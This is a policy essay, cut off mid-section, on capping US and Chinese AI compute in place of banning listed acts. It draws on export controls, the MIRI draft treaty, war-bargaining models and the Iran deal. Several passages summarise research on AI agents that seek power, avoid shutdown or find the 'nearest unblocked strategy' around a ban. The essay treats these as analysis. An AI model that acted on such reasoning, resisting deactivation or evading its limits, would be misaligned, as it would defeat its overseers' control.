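# Capping a State's AI Power and Resources Instead of Banning Listed Acts

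## Two kinds of limit: banning listed acts and capping outcomes

International limits on artificial intelligence (AI) can take two forms. An enumerated ban lists forbidden acts or items and permits everything else, as in a treaty clause against training AI systems above a certain size. An outcome cap limits what an actor holds or causes, by whatever means, as in a clause that holds each state to a fixed number of AI chips. Most of the rules that legislators and researchers have drafted for advanced AI are enumerated bans. Few authors have worked out an outcome cap between rival states in full, so anyone judging the idea has to piece it together from arms control, export rules, the study of regulation and research on goal-seeking AI systems.

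Suppose that the United States and China each fear that the other's AI will one day be used to dominate them. The natural promise would be that neither country's systems will aim to subjugate the other, but neither side could check it. A government can hide or change its purposes, and an AI system's objectives are obscure even to the people who built it. A modern system's behaviour depends on hundreds of billions of numerical weights set by a training process, rather than on instructions that engineers write line by line. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that no one can say with certainty why a system made a particular choice, or how it would act in unfamiliar situations. Negotiators therefore rely on what they can observe, such as training runs, chips and data centres.

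The two governments have agreed on little so far. In September 2026 they decided to open a channel for handling AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). In November they agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions, but neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

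### Caps on holdings, shares and effects

The most obvious thing to cap is compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure a stock of them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would have the same peak speed. One H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in AI work.

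A cap on holdings sets an absolute figure, say two million H100-equivalents per state. A share cap sets a fraction of a total, or a ratio to a rival's holdings. For example, US congressman John Moolenaar has proposed a ceiling on China's compute relative to America's. Share caps suit governments that care mainly about who is ahead. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that whoever wins superintelligence wins. An absolute cap will do little to reassure a leader who thinks in those terms, because one side can reach it sooner than the other.

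A cap on effects would limit the total change that a state's AI makes to the world, measured against some baseline such as the same world without that AI. Of the three caps, this one comes closest to limiting what rivals fear, but it is by far the hardest to measure. Similar measures exist for single AI agents. One of them, attainable utility preservation, penalises an agent for changing its own ability to pursue other goals. Nobody has tested whether such a formula would work for a whole country.

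### Why a list leaves routes open

Consider­ing only how well each plan serves its goal, an agent may rank its possible plans and carry out the best one. If a ban removes some of those plans, the agent carries out the best one left. If there are many plans, that one may differ from the forbidden plan in little except the feature the ban named. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called this the "nearest unblocked strategy" in a mid-2010s entry for Arbital, an online reference work. He had in mind programmers who patch an AI system's goal whenever they dislike a result, and who keep getting slightly different versions of the same bad result.

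Let U(p) be how well plan p serves the agent's goal, and H(p) the harm it does to others. Without any rule, the agent picks p*, the plan with the highest U. Under a ban, it picks p′, the plan with the highest U that is not on the banned list. The ban reduces harm by H(p*) − H(p′), which will be close to zero if the harm comes from reaching the goal, however the agent reaches it. A more capable agent considers more plans, so p′ will tend to be closer to p*. An outcome cap allows any plan with H(p) ≤ c, so harm stays within c if the parties can measure H. Usually they cannot, and have to measure a proxy, such as chips for power. The agent can then look for plans that score low on the proxy and high on H.

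States also work around lists of banned acts. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbade nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, so the United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and continued for nearly three decades. The treaty still achieved much of what its supporters wanted, because radioactive fallout came from the listed acts themselves. It did far less to slow weapons development, since underground tests also teach designers how to build better bombs. Lists work well when the harm comes directly from the listed acts. Dominance through AI seems more like weapons development, because a state could achieve it in many ways and its rival would object to the dominance itself, however it was achieved.

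### Chips that fit just below the line

The best-documented case in AI comes from American export controls, which the US imposed on China without any agreement between the two. In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce began to require licences for sending advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if its interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, was at least 600 gigabytes a second and its processing score was at least 4,800. The processing score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, with an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes a second and a processing score of 4,992.

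Within about a month Nvidia had a chip for Chinese customers called the A800, an A100 with the interconnect cut to 400 gigabytes a second and the same processing score. In 2023 it made the same change to the H100 and sold it as the H800. The H800's processing score was about 15,800, more than three times the threshold, but it needed no licence because its interconnect speed was below the other threshold.

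The department closed this route in October 2023 by dropping the interconnect test and adding a measure of processing score per square millimetre of chip. For a large chip of moderate density, controls now began at a score of 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a threshold, the department would control it the very next day. The H20 nevertheless needed no licence until April 2025, when the government controlled it using a different pair of measures, memory bandwidth and interconnect speed. That summer the government changed course and agreed to grant licences.

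Nvidia broke no rule. Each version of the list was in force for a year or more before officials restricted the chip designed around it. The list had some effect, since an H20 reaches only about 15 per cent of an H100's peak speed and is poor for training. But it has more memory than an H100 and reads that memory faster, which matters a great deal for running a trained system.

The rule also applied to each chip separately, so it did not limit how many could be exported. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2024 that Nvidia would ship about a million H20s to China that year. Each H20 scored 2,368, and an export rule with a performance threshold of 2,400 treats a million such chips the same as one. A cap on China's total holdings would count them as roughly 150,000 H100-equivalents, and slightly reducing each chip's performance would gain the buyer very little.

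### Two current lists

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) gives it little chance of passing. The bill would outlaw systems that outperform humans cognitively in most domains and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new federal department had written rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

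The most relevant part of the bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed even one of six "precursor" traits. According to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a Reason opinion piece against the bill, the list begins with the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and includes hacking into computers. Roll Call reports that it also includes helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

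It is better to list traits than techniques, because a developer cannot escape the rule by building the same ability in a new way. But a list of traits can cover too much as well as too little. The sponsors' press release described today's models as already able to hack and to automate research, and Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the systems the leading laboratories now run. The ban's scope also depends heavily on single words. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar from earlier in September, put the line at systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The definition at introduction covered only systems that exceed it, which leaves human-level systems outside the ban unless one of the six traits applies. A state could also run any number of copies of a system with none of the traits, whatever the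 effect on its rivals.

MIRI's draft agreement is the most detailed proposal for a treaty between the United States and China, with other countries to join later. Its central rules limit training. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. MIRI's *Summary* separately prohibits post-training, the further training of an existing model, above 10^23 operations. These limits are strict, since about 30 models had already passed 10^25 by 2025, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from that year, took roughly 4 × 10^24.

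The draft forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities, so that compliance with the training rules can be checked. That much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit fits the thresholds well, since sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would need about two weeks to reach 10^22 operations and about four years to reach 10^24.

Scher and colleagues also anticipate in their draft that AI could keep improving through better algorithms even if large runs were forbidden, so they add restrictions on research. The restricted fields include more efficient chips, training spread across many sites, and methods that sharply reduce the computation a capable system needs. A technical body could revise the thresholds as the field moved, and its director could make emergency changes lasting up to thirty days. These powers are meant to keep the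 list current with less delay than the year or more that officials took to catch up with Nvidia.

The training rule is still a ban on an act, even though it is stated as a number, because it limits the size of each run and not how many runs a state may do. Under a limit of 10^24 operations per run, a state could lawfully do a thousand runs of 9 × 10^23 operations, subject to the inspectors' approval. With a million H100-equivalents at half of peak speed, it could complete a run of the maximum size about every 33 minutes. An outcome cap would limit the total, for example to 10^28 operations a year for all of a state's AI work, so each run would use up part of an allowance. The rule about 16 H100-equivalents is closer to an outcome cap, since it limits what people may hold in one place, but MIRI lists no ceiling on a country's total stock in monitored facilities. Two states could both comply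 while one held ten times the other's chips and ran ten times as many copies of existing systems. This is not a serious defect in a treaty meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, but it would be in a treaty meant to stop either state from dominating the other.

### Why resources are the usual thing to cap

If there are too many plans to list, the parties can instead limit the power and resources that nearly all of them require. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most objectives are easier to achieve with more of both. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine that was set to prove a mathematical conjecture and turned the whole Earth into computing equipment to raise its chances, even though the goal itself was harmless.

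*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gave this claim its first formal treatment. Turner defines the power of a position as an agent's average ability to achieve various possible goals from there. The main theorem is that in a range of environments, most reward functions (scoring rules that define a goal) have an optimal policy that keeps options open and avoids deactivation.

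In a toy case, a machine can either accept being switched off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. Each of the four final states has a different reward, and only the final state counts. The four rewards can be assigned in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest reward is on a state the machine can reach only by staying on, so an optimal machine stays on in three quarters of the cases. If staying on led to 99 possible final states instead of three, it would stay on in 99 cases out of 100. "Most" in the theorem refers to this kind of count over rearrangements of rewards.

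The assumptions are strong. The environment is a Markov decision process, which here means a finite set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them under each action. The agent knows which state it is in and acts optimally, and the strongest results also require it to care about the far future. The larger set of options must contain something equivalent to a copy of the smaller one. A later chapter of Turner drops optimality and requires only that the decision procedure be retargetable, meaning that changing its parameters can direct it toward different outcomes.

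Critics mainly object that counting reward functions does not predict how real systems will behave. Developers choose data and rewards with some care rather than picking a goal at random from all possible rearrangements, and the resulting system may not maximise any reward. Turner came to agree with much of this, and in 2024 warned against using the result on optimal policies to predict what trained systems will do. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objected on other grounds in *Instrumental Divergence?* (2024). Gallow drew an agent's desires at random and found a bias towards choices that leave more choices later, but no general bias towards acquiring resources.

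This damages the case for capping a state's resources less than it might seem. If the theorems applied, they would predict that an agent will seek resources. A cap needs only the weaker premise that a state or AI system bent on dominance would find it hard to do without them. None of the theorems covers states in any case. The premise rests on ordinary facts about chips, which are as useful to a weapons laboratory or a surveillance ministry as to a hospital. A rival can therefore limit them without knowing which use the owner has in mind. The drawback of limiting chips regardless of their use is that the cap takes them from the hospital too.

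### When outcome rules work

Scholars of regulation have compared these two kinds of rule for decades, calling them prescriptive standards and performance standards. A prescriptive standard might require a factory to install a particular filter, while a performance standard would limit how much pollution the factory may emit and let it choose how to comply. Cary Coglianese, Jennifer Nash and Todd Olmstead, in *Performance-Based Regulation* (2003), write that performance standards are attractive because firms can choose cheaper methods and the rule does not go out of date whenever the technology changes. Coglianese and David Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), write that prescription works if the regulated parties resemble one another and the regulator knows which method is right for them, and that performance standards work if the regulator can measure the result at a tolerable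 cost.

Prescriptive rules suit AI poorly because methods change within months and the United States and China organise their industries quite differently. But the case for an outcome rule depends on measurement, which can fail, as it did with Volkswagen. Software in the company's diesel cars detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution while it lasted. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. The American regulator could order a recall and take the company to court. A state that doubts its rival's figures has no court to go to, so it would need better measurements than a domestic regulator does.

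By this standard, a cap on holdings has the best prospects of the three, because chips are specialised and expensive, and frontier work takes thousands of them. Scher and colleagues rely on the same facts for checking their training limits. A cap on effects has the worst prospects, because no instrument measures how much a country's AI has changed the world. A share cap needs everything a cap on holdings needs, twice over, because each side's allowance depends on the other side's stock. If the rule is parity, a state that overestimates its rival's chips by a fifth will believe it may hold a fifth more than the treaty allows.

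## What a cap must prevent, and how quickly a breach must be noticed

Before negotiators can set a cap, they must decide what it should prevent. Besides domination, they have to consider that a rivalry can turn violent well before either side dominates, because the side that is falling behind may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. Political scientists trace this danger to a commitment problem, in which a state that expects to grow stronger cannot guarantee that it will keep its promises once it does.

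James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the standard account of how a shift in power can lead to war. War destroys things that both sides value, so there is always some peaceful division that both would prefer to fighting. A rising state can offer such a division now, but once it has grown it can demand more, and no higher authority will hold it to the old terms. If its rival foresees a loss of power that is large compared with what a war would destroy, the rival does better to fight at once.

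In this account, two states can go to war without malice, even though each knows the other's strength and motives and would like to avoid war. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it never expects an invasion. Fearon's example is Russia before 1914, whose growth German and Austrian leaders feared. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but the promise would have been worth little, because a stronger Russia would have had good reason to push harder there and Austria would have had to accept it. Fearon claims only that this fear may have made German leaders more willing to risk war, not that it caused the First World War by itself.

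A promise never to use AI for domination has the same weakness, even if the government that makes it is sincere. Fearon also describes a solution, which is the basis of the argument for caps. A rising state can gain by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, since its rival then has less reason to attack. In classical European diplomacy, the great powers expected a state that gained territory to let others make compensating gains. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state builds superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war.

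### A worked example

Powell (2006) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that bargaining breaks down if the shift in power from one period to the next is worth more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. The example below applies this reasoning to invented numbers.

Two states divide a yearly flow of benefits. This year's benefits are worth 1, and each later year's are worth nine tenths as much as the year before, so all later years together are worth 9. If the states go to war, the winner takes all the benefits from then on, but each side loses a tenth of the total still at stake. One state is declining and would win a war today with probability 0.6, so its expected value from fighting now is 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5.

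Next year the declining state's chance of winning will fall to 0.2. The rising state could then win with probability 0.8 and, after losing a tenth to the war, expect 0.7 of the future benefits by fighting. It won't settle for less, which leaves at most 0.3 for the declining state. Even if the rising state also gives up all of this year's benefits, peace is worth at most 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 to the declining state. Fighting now is worth 5, so it fights. The rising state can then expect 3, and the war destroys 2 of the 10 they had to share. In Powell's terms, the rising state can secure 3 by fighting now and 6.3 by waiting a year, and this shift of 3.3 is larger than the 2 that peace would save.

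A cap could slow the rising state enough to keep the declining state's chance of winning at 0.45. Peace could then give the declining state up to 1 + 9 × 0.55 = 5.95, more than the 5 it would get from fighting. The break-even chance q solves 1 + 9(q + 0.1) = 5, so q is about 0.34. The cap can therefore allow the declining state's chance to fall considerably, as long as it stays above about 0.34.

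This assumes that the rising state concedes as much as it credibly can. In Fearon's version, the rising state makes the demands and leaves its rival just enough to prevent a war. The declining state's later share is then q − 0.1 instead of q + 0.1, and the break-even chance rises to about 0.54. With a later chance of 0.45, the declining state could count on only 4.15, so it would still fight. States that expect hard bargaining from each other therefore need a much tighter cap. They also need to know how much a given number of chips changes a state's chance of winning, which nobody knows.

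An advantage from striking first can create the same problem even without long-term growth. Fearon shows that no peaceful settlement will hold if attacking first, rather than waiting to be attacked, raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. With the costs in the example, that threshold is 0.2. Powell treats this as another shift in power, because a state that waits lets its rival strike first. Fearon doubts that leaders often face such an extreme choice. It still matters for how rivals check a cap, because a state that lists its data centres to reassure the other side also tells it where to attack.

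### Half of all resources

If no one knows how chips convert into power, negotiators might look for a threshold that matters whatever the details, such as half of all resources. In *The Balance of Power* (1989), Ordeshook, Niou and Rose call an international system stable when no state faces the loss of its sovereignty. In the simplest form of their model, the coalition with more resources wins any conflict and can take what the losers had. The other states can therefore unite to defeat any state that holds less than half of the total, but once it holds more than half, it can defeat them all.

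A cap against domination only has to ensure that every state keeps its sovereignty. This is a weaker condition than resource stability, in which the distribution of wealth and power changes only because some economies are more vigorous than others. The cap can therefore let states' shares change a lot, as long as no share reaches the level at which it would endanger another state's sovereignty.

The line depends heavily on third parties. If the United States and China were alone in the world, one of them would be over it unless they were exactly equal. Other states make a lead between the two matter less, but only if they would join forces against the leader, and many of them are American allies. The simplest model also omits growth, preventive war, the costs of fighting and geography, which later chapters add. Nuclear weapons complicate the picture further, because a state with a small fraction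 of the world's resources can use them to deter a much richer one. A country with half of the world's chips also doesn't necessarily have half of its resources, since it could still depend on others for food, fuel or machine tools.

Political scientists have long disputed whether peace is more secure when power is evenly balanced or when one side is clearly stronger, leaving the weaker side little hope of winning (Powell 1996, *Stability and the Distribution of Power*). Siverson and Tennefoss found an even distribution more stable, while Kim and Moul found the opposite. Half is therefore a plausible upper limit on one state's total power, but a poor guide to the best cap on its chips.

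### Caps on levels and caps on growth

A level cap limits how much a state holds at any time, while a growth cap limits how much it may add in a year. Powell's condition for preventive war depends on how much power shifts in each period, so a growth cap addresses that risk more directly.

In the worked example, the declining state's chance of winning a war fell from 0.6 to 0.2 in a single year. If it fell in four equal yearly steps instead, the rising state could concede all the benefits of the first four years and 30 per cent of everything after that. Peace would then be worth about 5.4 to the declining state, slightly more than the 5 it gets from fighting. The growth cap would remove the reason for war, though the declining state's chance of winning would still end at 0.2.

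Fearon studied a related case in 1996, in which states bargain over territory that adds to military strength. When power changes smoothly with territory, there is no war, and the stronger side takes one small concession after another. The weaker state eventually loses nearly everything if small gains in territory greatly improve the odds of victory, but if they matter less, the concessions usually stop at a rough balance. War becomes possible again if a small gain, such as a mountain pass, makes the odds jump.

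AI could have jumps of that kind. A state that added chips at a steady, permitted rate might reach the point at which its AI systems could take over most weapons research, and its power would then grow much faster than its stock of chips. A cap on the growth of that stock would not prevent the jump, but a cap on its level would if it were set below the point where the jump occurs, assuming anyone knew where that was. A level cap alone, however, would let a state that starts far below the limit reach it within a year, and such a rapid buildup may alarm a rival. An agreement meant to avert both preventive war and slow domination would therefore need both kinds of cap.

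### The year of warning in the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers shows how negotiators can turn a feared outcome into limits on particular quantities. They worked backwards from breakout time, defined here as the time Iran would need to accumulate enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. One bomb requires roughly 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to more than 90 per cent, according to *Section 3* of the Arms Control Association's guide to the deal. American negotiators were instructed to seek a breakout time of one year and keep it there for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020).

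The resulting limits were specific. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2015) lists how long each would last.

| Quantity | Before the deal | Under the deal | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges installed | more than 19,000 | 6,104 | 10 years |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | about 10,200 | 5,060 | 10 years |
| Low-enriched uranium | about 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
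| Breakout time | 2–3 months | about 12 months | at least 10 years |

Iran also agreed to enrich uranium no further than 3.67 per cent, using only its first and least capable type of centrifuge. The danger depended on all these limits together. A larger stockpile gives a state a head start, and more or better centrifuges let it work faster, so negotiators could relax one limit and tighten another without changing the breakout time. An AI agreement could make similar trades, for example by allowing a state more chips if it keeps them where inspectors can watch them.

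Breakout time did not include the time Iran would still have needed to turn the material into a working weapon, which the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* puts at several months or longer. It also did not account for how unlikely any state was to gamble on one untested bomb. These omissions made the estimate cautious. But the one-year figure applied only to sites that inspectors knew about, and American intelligence agencies thought Iran more likely to build a bomb at secret sites than to break out openly. The deal therefore also relied on inspections elsewhere.

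Analysts disagreed about how long the year of warning would last. The Arms Control Association expected limits on newer centrifuges to hold Iran's enrichment capacity steady from year 11 to year 13. After seeing Iran's unpublished plan for those centrifuges, the Institute for Science and International Security (2016) estimated a breakout time of only four months by year 13. A treaty can thus provide less warning over time if its terms allow capacity to grow.

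The deal did not last long enough to test either forecast. Donald Trump withdrew the United States in 2018 and re-imposed sanctions, and Iran then exceeded the deal's limits. By December 2020 its breakout time was down to three or four months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021). The Association's *Restoring the JCPOA's Nuclear Limits* notes that Iran could put advanced centrifuges back into storage but could not unlearn what it had found out by running them.

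In 2026 the United States and Iran fought a war that lasted more than three months. A memorandum in June ended it and opened 60 days of negotiations, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026). AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported that the draft required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium and waived American sanctions without permanently ending them. The limits in the 2015 deal had been measurable enough, but they could not stop a government that wanted to leave.

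### How much warning an AI cap could give

For AI, nobody knows the equivalent of 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. But suppose the parties agree on a danger level L, measured in H100-equivalents, and set the cap at C. If a state that stops complying can double its stock every D months, its breakout time is D × log₂(L/C) months. The ratio L/C measures the headroom between what the treaty permits and what the other side fears.

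If a state's stock of compute doubles every 12 months, a cap at half the danger level gives a year of warning. If it doubles every six months, the same cap gives six months, and a full year would require a cap at a quarter of the danger level. Global compute has lately doubled in less than a year, so six months may be the more accurate doubling time. A single state's stock could grow more slowly if it had trouble buying chips, or faster if it had ordered them in advance.

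The warning time must also cover the whole period between the breach and an effective response. Suppose inspectors visit every three months, governments argue over the findings for two, and countermeasures take another four to work, for a total of nine months. With a 12-month doubling time, the cap can be no higher than about 59 per cent of the danger level, and with a six-month doubling time, about 35 per cent. These percentages are calculated from assumed delays, but they show why the cap must be lower when institutions respond more slowly.

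Hidden chips shorten the warning further. If a cap is set at half the danger level and a state secretly owns a fifth more chips than it allows, the warning shrinks from 12 months to just under nine. Better algorithms can also lower the danger level without anyone buying more chips. If they halved the number of chips a dangerous project needs, the same cap would leave no margin. Negotiators in the Iran talks did not have this problem, because the amount of uranium a bomb needs changes much more slowly than the amount of computation an AI system needs.

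Not every response would restore the balance. If the rival starts building at the same rate after nine months, the violator keeps a lead of about 1.7 to 1 for as long as both double their stocks every year. Cutting off the violator's supply of new chips or imposing a penalty on the chips it already has would work better.

### Promises of restraint

A government might try to avoid these difficulties by keeping its lead and persuading rivals that it will not abuse that lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines what would convince an adversary that the United States would not threaten its survival, even if American AI made this easy. The paper does not analyze the alternative of preserving a balance of power, which is the purpose of a share cap.

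In the formal model, a state is either restrained or aggressive and sends a signal about which it is. The rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival waits, the state gains overwhelming power and decides whether to use it. A costly signal imposes a cost that either reveals what the state wants or changes its incentives. In this model, the rival learns nothing from money the state spends now, because an aggressive state has even more to gain than a restrained one from preventing an early attack and will pay just as readily. The same is true of payments that continue for years whatever the state does.

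A penalty for breaking the promise can work only if it outweighs what an aggressive state would gain from domination. A fine or a loss of reputation that looks enormous today may be trivial to a state that advanced AI has made far richer and less dependent on others. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. A state's intentions can also change, when a new government takes over or when the same leaders find that domination has become possible. A cap addresses the power-shift problem by keeping the future gain from breaking a promise small enough for ordinary penalties to matter.

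Patell and Guest also consider foreclosure guarantees, steps that would make domination very difficult or impossible. America might build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities, or that refuse to use them even when their operators ask. The rival would need to be sure that this was true of every powerful system it knew about and that no secret ones existed. Developers cannot yet make systems refuse reliably, and general research by a harmless-looking system might still lead to new weapons. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking large amounts of compute inside the United States. A cap on compute would also need that tracking, but inspectors would not have to establish what each system would do if asked.

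One of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas would suit a cap well. America could keep many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if America broke its promise. That would make the response to a breach much faster. A sufficiently powerful state might try to recover the chips by force, though it would then have to deal with its adversary and the host at the same time. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that an American government would accept such an arrangement today.

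The Iran nuclear deal offers a precedent for an automatic penalty. Its "snapback" clause would restore UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to continue relief, so no permanent member could block the penalty with a veto. But governments still had to carry out the sanctions. When Britain, France and Germany used the clause in 2025, Russia and China refused to accept that the sanctions were back in force. In June 2026, Arab News described the Council as deeply divided over them.

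### Whether AI can give a decisive advantage

The strictest caps make sense only if an AI lead could become a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that one state could impose its will on all others and keep doing so. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that it could. The paper distinguishes an advantage that leaves nuclear deterrence intact, such as a cyberweapon able to wreck a country's infrastructure, from a "strategic monopoly" that overturns deterrence. AI might overturn it by locating submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by improving missile defence enough to stop retaliation.

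Patell and Guest are much less sure. They cite work by Coates, Mitre and colleagues, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani, who argue that several demanding technical conditions would have to be met together. The leading state could use its advantage safely only if it brought the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. Finding most of an enemy's submarines would not be enough if the rest could destroy a dozen cities.

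The sceptics have the stronger argument about present capabilities, but there is still a case for a cap. In the worked example, the declining state fought over a fall in its chances from 0.6 to 0.2, which would have left it far from helpless. Nuclear weapons weaken its motive by increasing the losses it would expect from war. If each side expected to lose more than half of everything at stake, even the worst peace would be better for the declining state than attacking. Sabotage might bring far smaller losses. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to respond to a bid for AI dominance with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and they believe such projects are fairly easy to disrupt.

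Doubt about the future also makes an attack less attractive. Patell and Guest argue that limited reassurance may be enough when adversaries are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible or whether America would abuse it. In the worked example, suppose the declining state thinks its chance may either fall to 0.2 or stay at 0.6. If the rising state is as generous as it can credibly be, the declining state will attack only if it thinks the fall is more than about 64 per cent likely. That threshold drops to about 14 per cent if the rising state takes all it can get.

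## How a cap on a state's share of compute is written

Negotiators who want to cap a country's compute first have to turn a mixed collection of chips into one number. They can give each type of chip a weight for its performance, multiply the weight by the number of chips of that type, and add up the results. In symbols, state i's compute is

C_i = Σ_k n_ik × w_k

where n_ik is the number of chips of type k that count as state i's, and w_k is the weight of one such chip. The state's share of the world's compute is then

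s_i = C_i / Σ_j C_j

where the sum runs over every state, including i. If an H100 has a weight of 1, C_i comes out in H100-equivalents.

American export rules already contain a measure that could be used to weight chips under a cap. Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bits per operation. Nvidia designed its chips for China around this score. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, so its TPP is about 15,800. It performs twice as many 8-bit operations, which gives the same score. Nvidia's newer B200 performs 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, so its TPP is 36,000. If an H100 has a weight of 1, the B200's weight is about 2.3 and the H20's is only 0.15.

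A state with 100,000 H100s, 200,000 H20s and 50,000 B200s would have 350,000 chips but only about 244,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half of them from the B200s. The world's stock passed 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, so this state's share would be about 1.6 per cent.

Weighting chips by performance makes a large difference to how the two rivals compare. The research group Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate where chips end up. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10 per cent by performance, partly because it relies on weaker chips. On these figures, the average chip in China has about half the performance of the average chip elsewhere. A treaty that only counted chips would overstate China's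 share by four fifths, and would also let either side gain computing power by replacing weak chips with better ones.

### What the weight leaves out

TPP measures a chip's peak calculation speed. A chip running a trained model often has to wait for data from its memory, and TPP doesn't account for this delay. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, but SemiAnalysis lists it with 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, and it reads that memory at 4.8 terabytes a second instead of 3.35. A state with a million H200s would have the same C as one with a million H100s, though it could run large models considerably faster.

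Worldwide capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw 8-bit computing speed grew 2.6-fold, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. If a state had kept its total TPP flat over that year while its mix of chips changed as the world's did, its capacity to run agents would have risen by about 77 per cent without breaching a cap on TPP.

Multiplying by the number of bits also hides part of the B200's advantage over the H100. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so a developer whose model works with 4-bit numbers gets about four and a half times as many operations from a B200, though its TPP is only 2.3 times as high. TPP also excludes networking. The A800 would count the same as the A100 it is based on, despite its slower connections, and an A100 alone in a laboratory would count the same as one connected to thousands of others.

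Negotiators could use a weight that also counts memory and communication between chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index that adds both to raw speed. But the index depends on which tasks it covers, and each side would prefer tasks on which its own chips score badly, so that they use up less of its cap. Total processing performance (TPP) is crude, but a laboratory can check it. Laboratories can also check memory bandwidth, memory capacity and interconnect speed, all of which American exporters must now have an independent laboratory confirm before shipping certain chips to China. A treaty could therefore set separate caps on total TPP and total memory bandwidth, which would be simpler than agreeing on one perfect weight.

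The age of a state's chips matters less while sales are growing fast, because most chips are new. If sales grow 2.5-fold every year, the last two years' sales make up 1 − 1/2.5², or 84 per cent, of everything ever sold. Epoch AI notes that the last two years' sales would make up most of the total in its own data even if chips lasted forever. A cap that worked would change this. If a state could buy only enough chips to replace those that wore out, and its chips lasted six years, two thirds of its stock would be more than two years old. The parties would then care a great deal about when an old chip stops counting and who confirms that the owner has scrapped it.

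A cap also needs a rule for assigning chips to states. An American company may own chips in the Gulf and rent them to a Chinese customer, so the chips could count toward the state of the owner, the host or the user. The rule also needs to specify when a chip starts to count. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026, waiting for Beijing to approve large-scale imports. Those chips equal 4 per cent of the world's stock at the start of that year. Whether they belong in China's total depends on whether chips count when they are bought, cross a border or are switched on.

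### Absolute caps, world shares and ratios

Once the parties can calculate C, they can limit it in three ways. An absolute cap requires a state's compute, C_i, to be no more than a fixed amount K. A cap on the world share requires the state's share, s_i, to be no more than s. Because the state's own chips count towards the world total, its limit is s/(1 − s) times everyone else's compute, so a 10 per cent cap lets it hold up to one ninth of what everyone else has combined. A ratio cap requires C_i ≤ r × C_j, where j is the rival, so third countries' compute does not affect the limit.

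These limits soon diverge because the industry is growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

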